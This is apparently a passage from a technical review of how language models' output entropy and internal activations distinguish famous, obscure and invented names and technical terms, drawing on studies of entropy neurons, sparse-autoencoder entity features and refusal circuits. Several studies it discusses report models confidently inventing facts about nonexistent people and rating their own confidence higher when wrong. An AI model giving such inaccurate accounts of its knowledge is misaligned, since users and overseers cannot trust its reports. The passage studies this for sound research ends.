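0.95 · log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

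If 95% of people with such names are Polish, 0.95 is the right probability for the model to give, even when the person is invented. But measuring unfamiliarity by entropy would wrongly suggest that the model had learned more about the invented person than about the known term.

The same clue can make a stored fact look better established than it is. One prompt from Tighidet and colleagues states that Antonio Moreno communicates in English, but Phi-1.5 completes the next sentence with "Spanish". The model may have learned about a particular Antonio Moreno, but a guess based on his name would give the same result. A tester could distinguish these explanations by substituting an invented Spanish name and checking whether the probability of "Spanish" falls.

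### Neurons that adjust confidence

A model could also have internal components that lower its confidence whenever its prediction is likely to be wrong. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two groups of neurons that seem to do something like this. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers. When active, it adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the text so far.

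"Entropy neurons" are in the last layer and work through the steps that turn the hidden state into logits:

1. The neuron adds its pattern to the hidden state. The pattern lies almost entirely in directions that the final matrix, which computes the logits, nearly ignores.
2. Before that matrix, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the hidden state and divides the result by its standard deviation. The neuron has made the standard deviation larger, so everything else in the hidden state shrinks.
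3. The matrix turns the smaller hidden state into logits that are closer together.
4. Softmax turns these logits into a flatter distribution. The order of the tokens stays almost the same.

If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the most likely token stays the same, but the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits.

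To check that LayerNorm was responsible, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They repeated this while holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

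"Token-frequency neurons" change the logits more directly. They move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, Stolfo and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.63 between the entropy of a prediction and its distance from these frequencies. Uncertain predictions thus tend to resemble the overall frequencies, which are far from uniform. This very general fallback would favour common words after an invented name.

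One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but reduced it on confident wrong ones. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The same neuron was active in repeated text, which a model can predict very confidently by copying. When Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation there, entropy fell by up to 70%.

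The main experiments on entropy neurons used web text and repeated passages, so they did not test whether these neurons produce the spread after invented names. A direct test would switch the neurons off and compare the change in entropy for known and invented names. Later work gives some reason to expect a modest effect. Tighidet and colleagues switched off 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 and counted how often the model began to copy the false statement in its prompt. Among cases where it had given neither the learned answer nor the false one, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were switched off. Among cases where it had given the learned answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the effect reached 6.2%.

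GPT-2 can also work without the mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling while continuing to train the model. The entropy neurons became inactive because they no longer had a variable divisor to act on, but the loss on most text rose only slightly. On one broad collection of text, however, a very small number of passages raised the largest model's average loss from 2.4 to 130. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues removed passages with tokens that never occurred in the retraining text. They infer that the model was extremely overconfident on those few passages. A network can evidently respond to unfamiliar input with certainty, although it is unclear whether the loss of the entropy neurons contributed here.

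The mechanism probably exists in assistants as well as base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both. Differences in confidence must therefore come mostly from something other than these neurons.

### Ignorance and open-endedness

A flat distribution can mean that the model lacks a fact or that the text could reasonably continue in many ways. Researchers call the uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic and the uncertainty that would remain with perfect knowledge aleatoric. Any uncertainty after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is epistemic, because there is one right answer, while most of the uncertainty after "Vänern is" is aleatoric.

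There is a standard way to split the total. Training could have produced many different parameter settings θ, all compatible with the data D. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) writes the overall prediction for the next token t after a text s as an average over them:

p(t | s, D) = ∫ p(t | s, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The entropy of this average is the sum of two parts:

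total entropy = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information between t and θ

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which measures how much the individual predictions disagree. Suppose only two settings are plausible, and equally so. If both give Warsaw and Kraków 0.5 each, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives Warsaw a probability of 1 and the other gives Kraków a probability of 1, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A tester who sees only the averaged distribution cannot tell these cases apart.

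Invented names are hard to classify in this scheme. Two models that have learned nothing about Roman Lewandowicz may both assign probabilities that match the typical frequencies of Polish birthplaces. Because the models agree, the formula counts their uncertainty as aleatoric. In a sense this is correct, because he does not exist, so more training would not reveal where he was born. But a method designed to find epistemic uncertainty may then detect obscure real names and miss invented ones. It would detect an invented name only if the models made different confident guesses.

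Calculating the split for a large model is also difficult. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information cannot practically be estimated at this scale, and uses an approximation based on variance. Ahdritz and colleagues instead treated a larger LLaMA model as a stand-in for perfect knowledge. They examined its predictions for tokens where LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain, and aleatoric if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits.

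A linear probe on the small model's activations predicted these labels on new Wikipedia articles with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, while the small model's entropy gave only 0.54. The comparison is a little unfair to entropy, because all the tokens came from a narrow range of entropy and so differed little on that measure. Ahdritz and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in practice by leaving out tokens with intermediate values. When they included these tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75% for one pair of models. The result is still good evidence that activations contain information about the source of uncertainty that entropy lacks. However, the larger model would presumably be uncertain about an invented name too, and the method would then label the small model's uncertainty aleatoric.

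Their other method needs no larger model. The tester gives the model a prompt with a candidate answer, then a marker for a new document, then the same prompt without the answer. The model should copy the candidate if it lacks the fact, but not if it has learned that many continuations are possible. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 on LLaMA models but about 0.54, close to chance, on Pythia models. For invented names, this method has an advantage over the comparison with a larger model. If one sentence placing Lewandowicz in Gdańsk makes the model nearly certain of Gdańsk, the model probably had no competing fact.

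Recent work has not solved this problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) concludes that common uncertainty scores do not separate the two kinds, even in combination, and adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the answers of several models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by one model's own measure, the models disagreed more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Comparing models helps when each invents a different birthplace, but not when they all infer "Polish" from the same surname.

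### Choosing the prompt

A good prompt asks for something that has one answer for each person, differs widely between people and can't be guessed from the name. The table gives results predicted from the argument above, not measured, for a footballer the model has learned about and for an invented Polish name.

| Prompt | Known footballer | Invented Polish name |
|---|---|---|
| "X is" | Flat, many ways to continue | Flat, many ways to continue |
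| "By nationality, X is" | Concentrated, from a stored fact | Concentrated, from the name |
| "X was born in the city of" | Concentrated, from a stored fact | Flatter, over several Polish cities |

Only the last prompt should separate the names clearly. If the model has learned the birth years for the known group, a prompt for the year of birth might work even better, because a name is a weaker clue to a birth year than to a city. The tester should check the model's answers to confirm that it has learned them, since a flat distribution after a famous name may only mean that the model never learned that fact.

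Before comparing individual names, the tester can measure the fallback by running the prompt with many invented names of the same type and averaging the distributions. The entropy of the average limits how much lower the entropy for known names can be. In the nationality example it is 0.29 bits, so even a model that is completely certain about every known person can have an entropy only 0.29 bits lower for them than for the invented names.

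Comparing a prediction with the fallback is also more useful than measuring entropy alone. The divergence D(p‖q) measures how much a name changed the prediction, where p is the distribution after that name and q is the fallback for similar names. Suppose the fallback for the known term with three equally good continuations gives each of them 0.05. The divergence is then log₂(0.333/0.05), or 2.74 bits. For the invented Polish name it is close to zero, because other invented Polish names also lead to "Polish" at about 0.95. The known term therefore scores far higher, as it should. However, the calculation needs the full distributions, and the result depends on which names the tester counts as similar.

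The prompt should also contain no answer that the model could copy. Example sentences about other people can make their birthplaces more likely, and a list of options can make the model fall back on certain letters instead of certain cities, as in the experiments with B and C. For technical terms, the tester should avoid questions whose answers can be inferred from the term itself. For an invented kinase, "The enzyme X was first isolated from" is a better prompt than a question about what the enzyme does, although the model will probably still favour a few common laboratory organisms.

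## Experiments with well-known, obscure and invented names

A model's next-token distribution should be flatter after an invented name than after a famous one, at least when the prompt asks for something the model has learned and no stock answer dominates. Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models comes closest to fully testing this prediction. Its famous names include the ski jumper Adam Małysz and the poet Adam Mickiewicz, and its obscure names include lower-league athletes and small villages. The study covers four post-trained assistants with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7B model is a cut-down version of a larger Bielik. Brzezinka reports output entropy and semantic entropy only for athletes, so most of the evidence below concerns them.

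### Four measures on the same athletes

The study compares first-token entropy with semantic entropy over five sampled answers, with a linear probe, and with a measure of how widely activity spreads over the neurons of a layer. To calculate the spread, Brzezinka converts the activations a₁, a₂ and so on into shares:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The spread is then measured by either the entropy of the shares, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, or the inverse participation ratio, Σᵢ pᵢ². The ratio is 0.25 if four neurons have equal shares and 1 if one neuron has the entire share. The same entropy formula is used for next-token distributions, but here the sum is over neurons, so it does not measure confidence in any token. The measure is based on the idea that recalling a familiar person should activate a small set of neurons.

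The table gives the AUROC for separating well-known from invented athletes. For the three measures taken inside the model, it gives the best layer.

| Measure | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the name | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| First-token entropy | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Logit-lens entropy | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
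| Activation spread | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the two smaller models, first-token entropy does only slightly better than a count of the tokens in the name, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 11B model gives better evidence, because entropy scores 0.83 there, well above the token count's 0.61 and outside its interval of 0.49 to 0.73.

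Brzezinka reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a score of 0.73 could mean that entropy was usually higher for invented athletes or usually lower, though higher is the natural reading. Reporting the larger value also raises the chance level. With 42 names in each group and no real difference between them, the score would average about 0.55 rather than 0.5.

First-token entropy may do so poorly because of how the questions are worded. All three wordings in the study encourage a full-sentence answer, and if the models began by repeating the athlete's name, the uncertainty came only in later tokens. Asking the models to complete an unfinished sentence about a birthplace might give a much larger difference, and this would be easy to test on the same names.

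The logit-lens results fit this explanation. In the 1.5B model the best layer is the last one, practically the output, and the AUROC is almost the same as for first-token entropy. In the larger models the best layers are well before the end (35 of 60, 27 of 40 and 19 of 50), and the AUROC rises to between 0.94 and 0.98. The 11B model's entropy distinguishes the groups much better at layer 19 than at the output. Perhaps the middle layers already give more probability to words connected with a famous person, while the last layers prepare the next token, which may be just a repeated first name.

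The measures taken inside the model have an advantage because each figure comes from the best of dozens of layers. To check how much this matters, Brzezinka chose the layer using a random half of the names and calculated the AUROC on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The AUROC averaged 0.93 to 0.97 for activation spread and 0.98 to 0.99 for the probe, so the choice of layer explains little of the gap.

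Activation spread does, however, depend on how large values are clipped. A few neurons have enormous activations whatever the input, and Brzezinka clips the largest 1% of values so that these neurons do not dominate. The general result is robust to the choice of clipping setting. In the 1.5B model, the entropy version had a best-layer AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94 across four settings, and the study uses the one that scored highest. Figures for single layers are less reliable. At one layer, clipping the largest 5% reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.51.

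Some other internal measures did less well. The entropy of the model's attention, which describes how evenly it draws on earlier tokens, reached 0.84 to 0.99. A measure based on the hidden states of the whole prompt varied between 0.67 and 0.94 with no clear trend. In the other three domains, activation spread separated well-known from invented names at 0.95 to 1.00. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians also worked on the other two groups, at 0.985 or better, so it must have picked up something more general than sport.

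### What the obscure names rule out

A score that reflected only familiarity would separate famous from obscure athletes but not obscure from invented ones, and a score that reflected only odd spelling would do the opposite. For activation spread and token count, the AUROCs were:

| Comparison | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, well-known against obscure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
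| Spread, obscure against invented | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Token count, well-known against obscure | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Token count, obscure against invented | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first row is the strongest evidence in the study. Activation spread separates the two groups of names almost perfectly, and invented spellings cannot be the reason because all the names belong to real people. For the two larger models, the names are also well matched in length.

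The second row shows that familiarity does not fully explain the results either. The true effect of spelling is probably smaller than these values suggest, because the models may have learned a little about some of the obscure athletes. There may be no difference in the 1.5B model, since shuffled labels could produce a best-layer result of about 0.70 in a comparison of this size.

The second row implies that a low familiarity score is a poor guide to whether a person exists, though it suggests that the model has learned little about the name.

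This control has not been applied to first-token entropy. Brzezinka compares the entropy for well-known and invented athletes but gives no figure for obscure ones. Spelling or length could therefore account for much of the range of 0.68 to 0.83. This is a serious gap, and the data needed to fill it require only one forward pass per name.

### Invented athletes get more consistent answers than obscure ones

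Semantic entropy does pass the control. It separates well-known from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93, which is better than its 0.71 to 0.83 for well-known against invented ones. The group averages show why:

| Mean semantic entropy | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Obscure | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Invented | 1.42 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

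If these values are in nats, as is usual, five answers with five different meanings would score 1.61. Answers about the obscure athletes score close to that in the 1.5B and 7B models. Larger models give much more consistent answers about well-known athletes, as one would expect.

In all four models, the answers about invented athletes agree with each other more, and so have lower semantic entropy, than the answers about obscure real athletes. Lower semantic entropy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is more familiar with a name.

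The 7B model's AUROC is 0.93 for well-known against obscure names (interval 0.87 to 0.97) and 0.71 for well-known against invented names (interval 0.60 to 0.82). Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. In the 1.5B model the difference is only 0.07 and could easily be noise. The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they belong to one family and answered questions about the same names.

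One plausible cause is that a model with only a Polish man's name to go on may give the same stock answer each time, such as that he is a footballer. An obscure real name can interfere with this, because the model may have seen it a few times, and those occurrences may make the right sport more likely in some samples and not in others.

Obscure names may also belong to several people. A lower-league footballer may share his name with a professor and a town councillor who also appear in the training data. Because the question is only "Who is X?" and doesn't mention sport, five samples could describe three different people. An invented name should belong to fewer real people.

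The model may also associate an invented name with a single famous one, such as "Lewandowicz" with "Lewandowski". Brzezinka checked the invented names by hand for possible confusion, so this is probably not the main cause. Finally, the scoring method could contribute. Claude Sonnet 5 grouped answers by meaning, and vague answers are easier to group together than specific ones. If the models' answers about invented athletes were vaguer, semantic entropy would fall without any increase in the models' confidence.

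The study's published files include all five answers for every athlete, so someone who reads Polish could compare these explanations, perhaps starting by counting the professions given for each name.

Refusals can't explain this result. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified all 2,520 answers about athletes and found two refusals and one hedged reply. The rest were direct statements, including the answers about invented athletes. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining.

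But refusals would matter a great deal for Google's Gemma-4-12B. Given the same prompts, it refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the well-known ones. Five refusals have a semantic entropy of zero because they all mean the same thing, so anyone applying the measure to Gemma would have to separate them first.

### True and false answers about famous people

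A model can be familiar with a person and still get facts about him wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers about the 42 well-known athletes. Under a strict rule, all five answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. Under a more lenient rule, which tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

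Activation spread changed very little over the same range of model sizes. In the 1.5B model it separated famous from invented athletes with a score of 0.95, although the model got no famous athlete fully right under the strict rule. A name can therefore be highly familiar to a model even when the model is very unreliable on facts about it.

Brzezinka then tested whether any measure could separate true from false answers within the well-known group, using the lenient judge's verdicts and three thresholds: all five answers correct, at least four, or at least three. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and threshold left at least eight athletes on each side of the threshold. In those combinations, activation spread scored between 0.68 and 0.78, and the probe between 0.58 and 0.93.

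The 0.93 comes from the 11B model, where only nine athletes counted as wrong. In the same comparison, first-token entropy reached 0.70 and activation spread 0.68. With 42 names and dozens of layers to choose from, chance can produce values close to 0.7. The probe's result might be real, but confirming it would take a larger sample.

A measurement taken before the answer starts would have trouble detecting a false title, because the title may come ten or twenty tokens into the sentence, after the model has correctly given the athlete's name and sport. The model need not be uncertain at the first token.

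Semantic entropy appears to do better, with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models, and Brzezinka concludes that it better predicts correctness. But the comparison is unfair because the semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, and the answers about obscure and invented athletes are presumably almost all false. A score that only separated famous from unknown names would therefore do well. In the 4.5B model, the strict judge passed only two well-known athletes, so the 0.78 seems to depend on those two names. Semantic entropy should in principle have an advantage because it is based on whole answers, but the study doesn't test this on famous people alone.

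### How far these results reach

This is a preprint by a single author. Each comparison uses 84 names, and most of the main figures are uncertain by 0.03 to 0.06 in either direction, so Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences below about 0.05. Telling famous names from invented ones is also an easy test, and when every model scores above 0.94, the results can't show whether larger models recognise more names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) has since extended the design to twelve models and 1,440 Polish names of graded popularity.

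Versions of Claude judged the facts, grouped the answers and counted the refusals. If Claude has a blind spot about Polish sport, it could affect all three. The main comparison between famous and invented names doesn't depend on a judge, because the names were assigned to those groups in advance.

The main study covers one language and one family of models. A smaller check used two sizes of Gemma-4, which were not built specifically for Polish. Activation spread averaged 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger across the four domains. It was weakest for athletes and musicians, where most of the well-known names are famous only in Poland. The smaller model's answers were fully correct for only 3 of the 42 well-known athletes, and the larger model's for 7. The "well-known" group must consist of names the tested model has learned about, which is another reason to check the answers before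 comparing entropies.

### Invented technical terms

Experiments with invented technical terms are few, and most of them score only the model's answers. The study closest to the question is Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*. It uses 106 real and 74 invented terms from medicine, finance, music, art, law, physics and history. The invented terms are modelled on real ones. The method, called self-familiarity, works like a guessing game:

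1. The model writes a short explanation of the term.
2. The software removes the words of the term from the explanation.
3. The model has to name what the explanation is about, and a search finds its most probable reply that contains the original term.
4. The probability of that reply is the familiarity score.

A good explanation of a real drug should be specific enough to identify the drug's name, but an explanation of an invented drug is likely to be too generic to identify any one name.

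Luo and colleagues compared this score with simpler ones calculated from the explanation itself. The table gives each score's AUROC for four chat models from 2023, which were asked to explain one term at a time.

| Score | Vicuna 13B | Falcon 7B | MPT 7B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mean log probability | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Lowest log probability of any token | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
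| Similarity of ten sampled explanations | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Self-familiarity | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The scores based on token probabilities carry only a little information about technical terms, as one would expect from averages over a fluent paragraph. Comparing several samples works better, possibly because the model invents a different explanation each time.

The first two rows are somewhat suspect. Perplexity is a fixed function of the mean log probability, so the two scores should rank the explanations in the same order and have identical AUROCs, but their AUROCs differ by as much as 0.13. The calculations must have used different text or different prompts, and the published formulas don't explain the difference.

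For each model, the unfamiliar group contains both the invented terms and the real terms that the model explained poorly, according to GPT-4's ratings. The AUROCs therefore measure a mixture of familiarity and explanation quality. The self-familiarity score is the probability of a reply containing the term, so a long or oddly spelled term will score low after almost any explanation, even if the model has learned a lot about it.

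Some real terms gave the same results as invented ones, as can happen when a name is introduced after a model is trained. For example, Vicuna gave a fluent but wrong description of Beyfortus, a newly approved drug at the time, and then failed to recover the name from its own explanation.

A second 2023 study, *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* by Liu, Wang and colleagues, looked at the next-token distribution itself and introduced a benchmark called UnknownBench. One part contains 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines, sports and countries, and 2,072 questions with the same wording about real ones. Most of the invented words came from an online generator of fantasy names. The other parts contain questions with false premises, and ordinary questions in which an invented word replaces a noun.

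Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4 performed best, declining 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 13B declined about 7% of each, so its answers gave almost no sign that a question was unanswerable.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of the first answer token in Llama 2 models was generally lower for answerable questions. The gap was clearer in the base models than in the chat versions. The appendix gives histograms but no AUROC, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Brzezinka's.

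The gap may be smaller in the chat versions partly because their replies open predictably, but the cause isn't certain. Liu and colleagues also had no group of obscure real words, and many of their invented words, such as "Ruksoup" and "Skewintenk", look strange, so some of the difference in entropy may be due to spelling.

Other inventions give the answer away. Asked about the ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", Claude 2 listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder.

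Invented terms made of ordinary words are common in later tests. For *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to make up 1,000 of them, such as "Turbo-jump dribble" in basketball. A web search showed that 210 of these were already in use, and further filtering left 784. Each question combined an invented term with a real one, which implied that both existed.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B gave valid answers to fewer than 6% of these questions. The scoring was demanding, since a valid answer had to mention both terms, treat the real one correctly, and either deny that the invented one existed or admit not knowing it. Even so, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 70% of comparable questions about two real terms. The experiment recorded no probabilities, so it can't show whether the models were less confident when they described something that didn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026)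 invents concepts on a larger scale by recombining parts of real names.

The recent paper *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* records entropy on questions about made-up medical syndromes and treaties, ordinary facts, true but implausible facts, and things nobody could answer. It tested models from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Entropy over the answer's tokens predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.757. The models' ratings of their own confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to claim more confidence when they were wrong.

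The 0.757 figure combines all the types of question, so it doesn't show how well entropy works on invented terms alone. It is also based on whether answers are correct, not whether the term appeared in the model's training data. None of these studies reports first-token entropy for well-known, obscure and invented technical terms under the same prompt. That comparison is needed to find out whether the results for athletes also hold for technical terms.

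## What the activations show that output confidence does not

In the Bielik models, activation measures separated famous athletes from invented ones much better than first-token entropy did. The activations evidently contained information about the names that the models' confidence in the next token did not reflect.

Output confidence could miss a lot of what a model has registered about a term. Entropy reduces the whole next-token distribution to one number, and the last layers may already have discarded something that the middle layers registered. The full set of logits retains more information than entropy does. The final hidden state determines all the logits, and in Gemma-4-12B that state has only 3,840 numbers, far fewer than there are logits, so someone who had all the logits could nearly work out the state.

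### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a linear probe, finds patterns in activations without labelled names. It is a small network that turns a hidden state x into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets low values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state and penalises non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The encoder detects whether a feature is present. Each row of the decoder matrix is the direction for one feature, and an experimenter can add it to the hidden state to strengthen that feature.

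In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, an older family of open models, to look for features that distinguish known from unknown names. They took the names of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Most of the "unknown" names were therefore real names that the model could not recall facts about, rather than invented ones.

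They measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference is the feature's separation score, so a feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked features by their lowest score, so that a feature that worked only for films could not come first. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

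In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the known-entity feature on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. As expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some new songs may share their titles with older ones, which would explain some of the misses.

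Ferrando and colleagues also measured the features' activations on sentences about invented things such as "Quixium alloy" and "the Vexnor device". They show activations for individual sentences but give no rates, so the evidence about technical terms is only anecdotal.

### Could the features only track token likelihood?

The last token of a famous name is often easy to predict from the tokens before it, as "Jordan" is after "Michael". The known-entity feature might simply respond to tokens that are easy to predict, and the unknown-entity feature to those that are hard to predict. Ferrando and colleagues call this the token likelihood hypothesis. If it were correct, a tester would learn little more from the features than from the surprisal of the name.

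They tested it on general web text. At each token, they recorded the feature's activation and the probability the model had given that token.

| Model | Feature | Share of tokens where active | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Known | 0.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown | 0.5% | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known | 0.9% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unknown | 0.9% | 0.009 |
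| Llama 3.1 8B | Known | 0.2% | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown | 2.6% | 0.047 |

The correlations are all close to zero, and the sign for the unknown-entity feature in Llama is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Ferrando and colleagues also found no substantial correlation with the entropy of the next prediction. The unknown-entity feature is inactive on nearly all of the many unlikely tokens in web text, so it can't be a general detector of them.

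But the test is weaker than the table suggests, because a feature that is rarely active will have a low correlation with token probability even if the two are related. For a feature that is either on or off, the correlation is

r = Δ · √(f(1 − f)) / s

where f is the share of tokens where the feature is on, Δ is the difference in average token probability between those tokens and the rest, and s is the standard deviation of the token probabilities. Suppose f is 0.005 and s is 0.35. Even if tokens with the feature on were less likely by 0.2 on average, r would be only −0.04. Ferrando and colleagues do report that tokens with an active unknown-entity feature tended to have lower probabilities than other tokens. A stricter test would use only the last tokens of names and match known and unknown names on the probability of that token.

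### Steering refusals and answers

A feature may be active on unknown names without affecting what the model does. To find out whether these features have an effect, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a feature's decoder direction d to the hidden state during a run:

x_new = x + α·d

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. They steered the chat versions of the models at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used 100 questions about unknown names.

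Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

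The sparse autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model, but their directions changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training probably connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour.

The interventions were strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The effect was also uneven. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. It declined to answer when α was between 200 and 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

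Steering also gave a clue to how recognition might affect ordinary predictions. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some carry facts from the last token of a name to the position where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads makes "NBA" and "Clippers" more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names. If fewer facts reach the answer position, the prediction there should move towards the fallback for similar names. Ferrando and colleagues did not measure this shift. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

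The model's answers about whether it knew a name reflected little of this. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it tended to favour "Yes" over "No" even for unknown names.

### A default refusal that recognition switches off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant from Anthropic, seems to treat refusal as the default. Researchers traced this behaviour with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features raise or lower each other's activity on a single prompt. The circuit works roughly as follows:

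1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about that person, features specific to the person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

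Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It apologised when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because nothing suppressed its default refusal. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. The default refusal also depends on the conversation format. Haiku continued with "pickleball" when given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of".

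The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the relevant fact. Haiku attributed a famous paper on image recognition to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not co-write it. Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model had learned about Karpathy in general, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. Without any intervention, it had declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

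Output confidence could easily fail to reveal this difference, since an apology can be as predictable as an answer. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

### How several tokens become one name

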